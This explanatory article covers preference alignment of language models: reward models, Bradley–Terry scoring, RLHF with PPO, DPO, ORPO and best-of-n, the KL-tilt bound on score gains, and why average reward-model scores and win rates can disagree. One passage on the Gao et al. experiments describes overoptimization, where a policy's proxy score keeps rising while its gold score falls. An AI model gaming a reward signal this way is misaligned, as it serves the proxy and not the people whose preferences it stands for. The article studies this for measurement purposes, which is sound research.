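# How preference alignment shifts reward-model scores, and why higher scores and higher win rates can disagree

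## Reward models, alignment methods and the two usual measures of success

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training that moves the model toward responses people prefer. It uses comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers usually report the result as either an average reward-model score or a win rate. The reward model is a second model, trained to predict people's choices, that scores the language model's responses. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the language model wins against some opponent.

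Win rates against different baselines can move in opposite directions. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) compared a new alignment method with an established one, direct preference optimization (DPO), on language models of three sizes, using a reward model as the judge. The new method's win rate over DPO rose from 41.7% for the smallest model (125 million parameters) to 70.9% for the largest (1.3 billion). Over the same range, its win rate over the supervised baseline, a model of the same size without preference training, fell from 84.0% to 78.0%.

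### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model receives a prompt, the text a user types, and generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Researchers therefore describe the model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y for each prompt x.

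Pretraining on a large body of text produces a policy that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then drifting into gambling legislation and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by experts or by a stronger model, and train the policy to make those responses more probable. The resulting SFT model is the supervised baseline for judging what preference training adds.

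Imitation alone gives a model no information about which responses to avoid. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses in a public set of dialogues, and found that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together. The model was learning the domain as a whole, including the kinds of responses it should avoid.

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w (w for "wins") and a rejected response y_l (l for "loses"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a short apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one recommends saying that you were busy, on the grounds that professors have to deal with it.

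A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt and a response. To connect these numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that one response beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp r(x,y_1) / (exp r(x,y_1) + exp r(x,y_2)) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)),

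where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Suppose the polite reply to the professor scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 about 1.65, and the predicted chance that a person picks the polite reply is 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and each further point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimizing the loss

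−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

on average over the dataset. If the person did pick the polite reply, the loss in the example is 0.20. If the person picked the blunt one, it is 1.70, and the training step pushes the two scores toward each other.

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic curve from a chooser who perceives the value of each response with a random error. These errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences are sometimes cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and that annotators differ from one another. No single set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a fitted reward model is at best a good summary of the choices behind it.

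### The missing zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the scores of both replies to the professor raises them to 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the predicted 82% and the loss unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Singling out one of these functions requires a convention that fixes the score of a reference response for each prompt.

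A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning. A score of 3 is not good in itself, nor is a negative score bad, and a response about cooking that scores higher than one about taxes is not necessarily better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behavior that results from using it. Researchers who want readable numbers choose a zero point themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift every reward model so that the starting policy averages 0. The difference between two policies' average scores is still meaningful if the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

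The loss does not determine the constants, but in a trained model they can still carry some information about where the good responses are. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, so responses to different prompts competed with each other. With raw scores from six reward models, the kept responses had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which does not change the rankings within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, including the three trained only on pairwise preferences.

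Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee that the level of a score tracks quality, so it would be rash to assume that it does. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34% to 64% of the variation in the same models' scores lay between prompts, while the human ratings showed practically no variation between prompts.

### Four ways to use preferences

Most alignment methods limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, usually measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, averaged over the responses that the new policy generates. For example, if the starting policy gives a polite reply half the time and a blunt reply the other half, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16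 = 0.37. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. A policy that had moved the other way, to 10% polite and 90% blunt, would also have a divergence of 0.37, because KL divergence measures the size of the change and not whether it was an improvement.

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses an explicit reward model and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy in small, capped steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. The goal is to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model, where β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because the policy could otherwise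 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The method is resource-intensive because, besides the policy and the reward model, developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference and usually train another model to estimate expected scores during training.

DPO drops the explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the KL-penalized objective: its ideal solution reweights the starting policy in proportion to exp(r(x,y)/β), an operation known as an exponential tilt. With β = 1, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 tilt the 50/50 policy of the example to 82/18. The same formula also runs backwards. The logarithm of new over old probability is 0.49 for the polite reply and −1.01 for the blunt one, and the difference between them is 1.5, just as it was between the original scores. Only the prompt's constant has changed, and Bradley–Terry preferences never depended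 on it. DPO therefore puts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in the place of the score, where π_ref is the reference policy, and minimizes the familiar loss directly over the policy:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Training needs the preference pairs and the reference model, and the policy generates nothing while it learns.

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, uses neither a reward model nor a reference model, and it combines supervised and preference training in one stage. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response plus a weight λ times a penalty, −log σ(log OR). The odds ratio, OR, is the odds P/(1 − P) of the preferred response divided by those of the rejected one, with P computed from the average log-probability per token. If P is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio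 is 4, and the penalty is 0.22. Hong and colleagues kept λ low, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, because penalizing the rejected style strongly can damage a model that is still learning the domain. Like DPO, ORPO learns offline from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO learns online from responses the policy has just produced. Raheja and Pochhi emphasize this distinction.

Best-of-n does not train the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, an explicit reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Since all the candidates answer the same prompt, the undetermined constant cannot affect the choice. The procedure still changes the distribution of responses, and Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the change as a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each additional unit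 of divergence takes nearly three times as many responses.

### Average score and win rate

Evaluators compute an average score by having a policy answer a set of test prompts, scoring each response with a reward model and taking the mean. The mean reduces the score distribution, the spread of scores across all responses, to one number. Because reward scores have no meaningful zero point, the mean is informative only when compared with another policy's mean on the same prompts from the same reward model.

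To compute a win rate, two policies answer the same prompts and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of decisions that go to the first policy, so 50% means parity. The judge can be a group of people, a language model instructed to choose the better answer, or a reward model, in which case the answer with the higher score wins. With a reward model, the win rate can also be calculated by averaging the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of counting wins. For the two replies to the professor, the polite one counts as a full win under the first method and 0.82 of a win under the second.

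A win rate depends on the opponent. When evaluators compare several policies against the same opponent, that opponent is called the anchor, and its strength can affect the win rate more than anything else. The best model of Hong and colleagues, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, won 91.41% of its comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following, and 12.20% on the second. The first version uses the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 as the anchor. The second uses the much stronger GPT-4 and also changes the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo, so the anchor may not account for the entire drop.

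Both measures are limited by the person or model doing the judging. A proxy score comes from a reward model or AI judge that stands in for human preference, during training or in evaluation. A gold score is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. Collecting enough human verdicts to serve as gold is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at every step to measure overoptimization, the point at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

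In such an experiment, "gold" describes a reward model's role. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where it had itself been a proxy for human labelers. The comparison of ORPO with DPO had no gold score. Hong and colleagues trained the PPO policies with a 350-million-parameter reward model and scored all the methods with a separate 1.3-billion-parameter one. This kept the PPO policies from being scored by the same model used to train them, but the larger model was trained on the same preference datasets, and its scores are also proxy scores.

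## How alignment methods move the distribution of scores

Alignment changes how often the policy produces each response, while the reward model's score for that response stays the same. The average score rises when high-scoring responses become more common. For simple score distributions, the largest possible rise depends only on the spread of the starting policy's scores and the KL divergence between the starting policy and the new one.

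### The exponential tilt

KL-penalized training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over the responses that π generates for a prompt x. The solution is the exponential tilt,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score: r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this expression into J gives

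J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so only π* maximizes the objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to show that any other policy falls short of the ideal by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

In the earlier example of the two replies to the professor, the polite reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the starting policy averages 1.25 and has no penalty. A policy that always gives the polite reply averages 2.0, but a penalty of 0.69 reduces its total to 1.31. The tilted policy, which gives the polite reply 82% of the time, averages 1.73 and has a penalty of 0.22. Its total of 1.51 is the highest any policy can reach.

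The tilt multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so it can be applied directly to the distribution of scores. Suppose that the scores for a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Without brackets, σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.) The tilted density of a score s is then proportional to

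exp(−(s − μ)²/(2σ²) + s/β).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(s − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The new distribution is therefore normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is σ²/β higher.

The cost in KL divergence follows from the same formula. The logarithm of new over old probability is r/β − log Z, so the divergence is the tilted policy's average score divided by β, minus log Z, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also derives. For normal scores, log Z equals μ/β + σ²/(2β²), which leaves

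KL = σ²/(2β²), and therefore shift = σ²/β = σ√(2·KL).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the mean rises by 1 at a divergence of 0.5. Halving β doubles the rise to 2 and quadruples the divergence to 2.

No other policy gets a larger rise from the same divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the gain is at most σ√(2·KL) if the starting policy's scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards. For every positive number t, the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2, and the smallest value of that expression is σ√(2·KL). A better training algorithm cannot beat this limit, and Mroueh notes that the rise could be faster only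 if the tails were fatter, with more very high-scoring responses from the starting policy.

Real scores are only approximately normal, so their distribution changes shape as it shifts. As 1/β grows, the mean rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy. If a prompt has a best possible answer, the variance eventually shrinks as the policy concentrates on that answer, and the mean rises more slowly. In the extreme case of the professor's two replies, the starting variance is 0.56, so the normal formula predicts a rise of 0.56 at β = 1. The actual rise is 0.48, because the variance falls to 0.34 as the policy shifts.

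*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that for a gentle tilt, the KL divergence is about (σ/β)²/2 plus one third of the skewness times (σ/β)³. A long right tail therefore increases the KL divergence for a given tilt. It also makes the average proxy score rise faster, and this effect is larger.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n reaches a similar average score in a different way. The best of n responses scores at most s only if all n do, so if F(s) is the share of single responses that score at most s, the share under best-of-n is F(s)^n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) expresses this as multiplying the probability of a response with score s by n·F(s)^(n−1). With n = 4, a top-scoring response becomes four times as probable, a median response half as probable, and a response at the 10th percentile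 1/250 as probable.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this weight, log n + (n − 1)·E[log F]. Under best-of-n, F is distributed like the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so log F averages −1/n. This gives the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

The following table gives the outcome for normal scores, relative to the starting mean. The tilt column shows how far the exponential tilt would raise the mean at the same divergence.

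| n | KL | Mean gain | Tilt's gain at the same KL | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00σ | −1.64σ | 0 | 1.64σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.70σ | −0.07σ | 1.00σ | 2.23σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 0.54σ | 0.95σ | 1.72σ | 2.73σ |

Best-of-n achieves a little over 90% of the tilt's gain in both cases but produces a differently shaped distribution. Going from one response to 16 raises the 5th percentile by about 2.6σ and the 95th by only 1.1σ, so the distribution narrows because low scores rise more than high ones. It also becomes skewed, with the 95th percentile 1.01σ above the median at n = 16 and the 5th 0.77σ below it. Mroueh proves that best-of-n never lowers any percentile of the scores relative to the starting policy, whatever the original distribution.

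Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change which response it selects. In an exponential tilt, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The KL column is exact only if the scores vary continuously and ties never occur. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the conventional formula is an upper bound when the set of responses is finite. With two equally likely replies, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is its value when the policy always gives the better reply. The formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. The formula is reliable for long, open-ended answers, where the policy almost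 never generates the same text twice, but not for prompts with a one-word answer.

### Raising scores without a reward model

DPO and ORPO usually raise reward-model scores, even though they do not use those scores in training, because they train on the same kind of preference judgments that reward models learn to predict. If people tend to prefer complete and polite answers, a reward model trained on their choices gives such answers high scores, and DPO or ORPO makes them more probable relative to the rejected ones. Scores on new prompts rise to the extent that this change generalizes beyond the training data.

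Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express DPO's ideal solution, the exponential tilt, through the share α of people who prefer y_w to y_l:

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

If 82% of people prefer the polite reply to the professor, the odds α/(1 − α) are about 4.5. With β = 1, a policy that starts at 50/50 should end up giving the polite reply 4.5 times as often as the blunt one. With β = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for DPO, the ratio should be about 3.3 million.

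Actual training stops well before that. It uses a limited number of pairs, usually with one verdict each, and developers end it when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. Choi and colleagues compared the ideal exponential tilt with a DPO run, which they repeated with three random seeds and scored with a separate reward model. At the same KL divergence, the trained policy achieved about half the tilt's gain. The experiment was small, but it suggests that σ√(2·KL) is not a reliable forecast of the gain from actual training.

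ORPO has no reference policy, so minimizing its loss does not produce a tilted version of one. The strength of its preference term depends on how well the model already separates the pair. Hong and colleagues show that the training step contains the factor 1/(1 + OR), where OR is the odds ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one. The factor is 0.2 when the odds ratio is 4 in favor of the preferred response and 0.8 when it is 4 in favor of the rejected response (OR = 1/4), so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong. The weight on the preference term, λ, also affects which probabilities move. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, a λ of 0.1 raised the probability of the preferred responses, and that of the rejected ones did not fall. With a λ of 1.0, both fell, but the probability of the rejected responses fell further.

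### Margins on dataset pairs

Reports on DPO often contain plots of "rewards" that show DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), or the implicit reward margin, the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. These values are calculated from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses already in the dataset, so they are not reward-model scores. A score distribution like those in the previous examples requires sampling new responses from the policy and scoring them with a separate model.

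If the supervised baseline is the reference policy, the ratio π/π_ref is 1 for every text, so all its margins are zero. But the responses it generates still have a wide range of reward-model scores.

A policy can have a positive margin and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response. Suppose that the reference policy gives the rejected response e^10, or about 22,000, times the probability of the preferred one. Such ratios are easy to reach in long texts, where small differences accumulate over many tokens. DPO might raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the preferred one. The preferred response would become more probable only once the loss fell below 0.31.

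Chen and colleagues measured how often language models get this order right, which they call ranking accuracy. Most preference-trained models stayed below 60% on common preference datasets. For example, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, ranked 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for response length. The ideal solution of its training objective would have reached about 98%. In a separate DPO run on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

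A policy with low ranking accuracy is not necessarily bad. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower total probability, which reduces the unadjusted accuracy. Adjusting for length is also a problem because nobody knows how to sample from length-adjusted probabilities. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rates judged by GPT-4 during DPO training. The two rose together early on, but once the policy had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

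The margin can also grow while the preferred response becomes less probable. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) plotted the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in a test set before and after they trained Llama 3-8B with DPO. The average fell for both, and it fell further for the rejected responses. One reason is that the two responses in a pair are often nearly the same, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. In one of their examples, both responses say that Dan got a Coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds only that he is the protagonist.

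Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the probability lost by the pair must go to other responses. These may be better or worse than the preferred response, and the margin doesn't show which. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor slightly below 1. This keeps the preferred response more probable but shrinks the margin on the dataset. In their tests, the resulting models beat ordinary DPO, so a smaller margin can accompany better generated responses.

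### Measured distributions

Hong and colleagues plotted reward-model scores for responses from OPT, a family of open language models, at 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the supervised baseline with PPO, DPO and ORPO on test prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged preferences. Most distributions were roughly normal, and preference training tended to shift them to the right of the baseline, by amounts that varied by method. ORPO's distributions were mostly at the far right, level with DPO's or further right.

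PPO was the exception, with an irregularly shaped distribution and a low average. Hong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and to using one reward model for training and another for scoring. They found the same general pattern on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The bell shapes make the normal approximation reasonable here, but they do not show that the methods performed an exponential tilt, because many other changes to a policy would also produce a bell-shaped distribution with a higher average.

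When Meta's developers built Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models released in 2023, they measured how the best score among n responses compares with the median. They generated up to 100 responses per training prompt and averaged the highest and the median score over the prompts. The maximum rose steadily with the number of responses, while the median stayed flat, because drawing more samples does not change the policy. The gap between them measures how much the policy could gain by learning to produce its own best responses every time. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.03σ with 4 responses, 1.77σ with 16 and 2.51σ with 100.

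Llama 2-Chat's developers exploited this gap in training. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, a method called rejection sampling, and added PPO in the last stage. Over successive versions, the worst answers disappeared and the score distribution moved to the right. The developers' explanation is that supervised training teaches a model to imitate even the poorly written examples in its data, while the reward model quickly learns to give such answers low scores. The shrinking left tail is expected from the best-of-n table and differs from the Gaussian tilt, which leaves the distribution's shape unchanged.

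The size of the gap also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. A higher temperature produces more varied responses, which raises the chance of an excellent one, but beyond some point the typical response gets worse. For a version of Llama 2-Chat trained with RLHF, the best of 10 to 100 responses scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature changed during training, so the developers had to readjust it. A score distribution therefore depends on both the policy and the temperature, and a comparison at one temperature may not hold at another.

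Preference training also reduces variety unevenly. On factual prompts, Llama 2-Chat increasingly gave the same answer even at high temperatures, while its answers to creative prompts stayed diverse. Hong and colleagues found that Phi-2's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 under ORPO and 0.80 under DPO, while Llama 2's had 0.90 and 0.89. Less varied responses probably have less varied scores, which would give later rounds of best-of-n a narrower range to select from. Neither comparison measured the spread of scores directly.

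### Reading a pooled histogram

The formulas for the tilt and for best-of-n apply to one prompt at a time. Published histograms usually pool responses to hundreds or thousands of prompts, and each prompt adds its own constant to the scores. These offsets widen the histogram, but the extra spread doesn't leave more room to raise scores, because alignment changes only the responses, not the prompts.

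Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 2. The variances add up to 5, so the pooled histogram has a standard deviation of 2.24. An alignment method that raises every prompt's scores by 1 shifts them by a full within-prompt standard deviation, but by only 0.45 of the pooled standard deviation. The histograms from before and after alignment therefore overlap heavily, which makes the improvement seem slight.

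With the between-prompt variation that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated for HelpSteer2, a shift of one within-prompt standard deviation would appear as only 0.6 to 0.8 of a pooled standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation is also the wrong σ for σ√(2·KL), because it would exaggerate the gain that a given divergence allows. Applying the tilt to a pooled set of responses can also change the mix of prompts, a problem Choi and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments. If cooking answers score 5 points higher than tax answers for no good reason, a pooled tilt with β = 1 gives the cooking answers about 150 times the weight of the tax answers.

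Horizontal scales are not comparable between reward models either. A shift of 2 points may be large for one model and small for another, depending on how they were trained and whether someone rescaled the output. Llama 2-Chat's developers "whitened" the scores before PPO by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the raw standard deviation is 4, a whitened point equals 4 raw points and the same β produces a tilt only a quarter as strong, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the score.

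Subtracting one policy's score from the other's on each prompt removes the offsets. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two pooled means, but it is much easier to measure precisely. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, suppose each policy gives one independently sampled response to each of 500 prompts. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.14 for the difference in means, while using the per-prompt differences gives 0.06.

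Sampling several responses per prompt is better still, because it also shows how much scores vary within each prompt. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and measured each gain from that prompt's average. They divided the gains by a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores to put the results for best-of-n and the exponential tilt in the same units. That many samples would be impractical for most evaluations, but even a handful per prompt is enough to separate a shift in the policy's responses from differences between the prompts.

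## Why a higher average score need not mean a higher win rate

If the same reward model scores the responses and judges the comparisons, the average score and the win rate come from the same numbers. They can disagree only because they are calculated differently.

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of two policies' responses to the same prompt, with each response sampled independently. Evaluators can summarize the difference between them in three ways:

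- The mean difference, E[r_A − r_B], is the average number of points by which A leads.
- The hard win rate, P(r_A > r_B), is the share of comparisons in which A scores higher. Ties usually count as half a win.
- The soft win rate, E[σ(r_A − r_B)], is the average of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, where σ(·) is the logistic function.

### Two methods and one baseline

In a hypothetical example, a supervised baseline's responses always score 0. Alignment method A makes a few responses much better and most slightly worse, while method B makes most responses slightly better.

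| Method | Scores | Mean difference | Hard win rate | Soft win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 on 20% of prompts, −0.5 on 80% | 0.6 | 20% | 50.1% |
| B | +0.5 on 90% of prompts, −0.5 on 10% | 0.4 | 90% | 59.8% |
| A, improved | +5 on 40% of prompts, −0.5 on 60% | 1.7 | 40% | 62.4% |

Method A has a higher average score than method B but a lower win rate of both kinds. Method A also averages 0.6 points more than the baseline, even though it loses to the baseline on four out of five prompts.

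If A's share of excellent responses rises to 40%, the two win rates disagree. The improved A has a higher soft win rate than B but a much lower hard win rate. It beats the baseline on the soft win rate (62.4%) but loses to it on the hard win rate (40%).

The measures can disagree because they weight large gains differently. One gain of 5 points offsets ten losses of 0.5 in the mean, but only about four in the soft win rate, because σ(5) is 0.493 above parity and σ(−0.5) is 0.122 below it. In the hard win rate, it offsets only one. If A gains 5 points on some prompts and loses 0.5 on the rest, it therefore needs the gain on 9.1% of prompts to match the baseline by the mean, 19.9% by the soft win rate and 50% by the hard win rate.

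The soft win rate also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by 10 changes A's soft win rate to 51.4% and B's to 51.0%, so A leads, as it does on the mean. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so the soft win rate behaves like an average there. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the soft win rates to 20.5% for A and 89.5% for B, close to the hard win rates.

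The hard win rate stays the same in both cases. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) treat this as an advantage, since best-of-n also selects the same response whatever the units. But the units of a Bradley–Terry reward model carry information, because a difference of 1 point means the model predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring response. The soft win rate uses that information, so it is meaningful only if the predictions are accurate and nobody has rescaled the scores.

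### When the measures agree

The conflict disappears if both policies' scores on a prompt follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Let A's mean be higher by Δ. The difference between two independent scores is then normal with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2, so

hard win rate = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The soft win rate also rises with Δ, so all three measures rank methods in the same order.

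Exponential tilting raises the mean of normally distributed scores by σ√(2·KL), so the win-rate formula simplifies to Φ(√KL). A tilted policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 from its starting policy scores one standard deviation higher on average and beats it 76% of the time. If σ is 1 point, the soft win rate is 67.5%.

This result depends on equal spread. Suppose the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of 1. One method raises the mean by 1 point and has a standard deviation of 3, while another raises it by 0.8 points and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first method beats the baseline 62% of the time and the second 76%, although the first has the higher average.

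A more general condition for agreement is first-order stochastic dominance. Policy A dominates policy B if A's score is at least as high at every percentile. If this holds on every prompt and responses are sampled independently, A does at least as well as B on the mean and on both win rates against any common opponent. This is because each measure averages an increasing function of the score, and the average of any such function is at least as high for A as for B. In the table, neither policy dominates the other, because B has more scores above 0 and A has more above 0.5.

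The exponential tilt and best-of-n both dominate the policy they start from, since they multiply each response's probability by a weight that rises with its score. In their ideal form, they cannot raise the average score while losing to that policy. But actual training can make some responses worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss was higher than at the start on 27% of the prompts, even though the overall loss fell. DPO loss does not measure response quality, but the result shows that an average can improve while many individual cases get worse.

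A policy can lose on most prompts even if its pooled score histogram lies to the right of the baseline's. Suppose that on three prompts the baseline scores 1, 2 and 3, and a new policy scores 3.1, 1.1 and 2.1. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new policy's scores are 0.1 higher at every position, but it loses on the second and third prompts. The win rate depends on which scores are compared on each prompt, and a pooled histogram doesn't show that pairing.

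*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) trains models to make the distribution of DPO's implicit rewards for preferred responses dominate the distribution for rejected ones. The method doesn't require paired responses, so developers can use separate collections of good and bad examples.

Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, this means sorting both lists and matching them position by position. A loss can then penalize every position where the preferred response has the lower value. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes this as a relaxation of dominance. *PLOT* (2026) instead applies optimal transport to the model's distribution over tokens.

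Like the implicit reward margin, dominance of preferred over rejected responses concerns only responses already in the dataset, so it does not guarantee that the trained policy's reward-model scores will dominate the baseline's.

### Win rates level off while scores keep rising

The average score can keep rising after the win rate has nearly reached its maximum of 100%. If scores are normally distributed, tilting the starting policy to raise its mean score by 1, 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations gives win rates of 76%, 92%, 98.3% or 99.8% against the original policy. The first standard deviation adds 26 percentage points to the win rate, and the fourth adds 1.5.

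For best-of-n, the win rate over the starting policy is n/(n + 1), as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy, and the starting policy draws one more as the opponent. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). This holds for any score distribution without ties.

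The table compares this win rate with the average gain when scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the chance that the selected response scores above the 95th percentile of the starting policy's scores.

| n | Win rate over the starting policy | Mean gain | Chance of beating the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03σ | 18.5% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77σ | 56.0% |
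| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51σ | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24σ | almost 100% |

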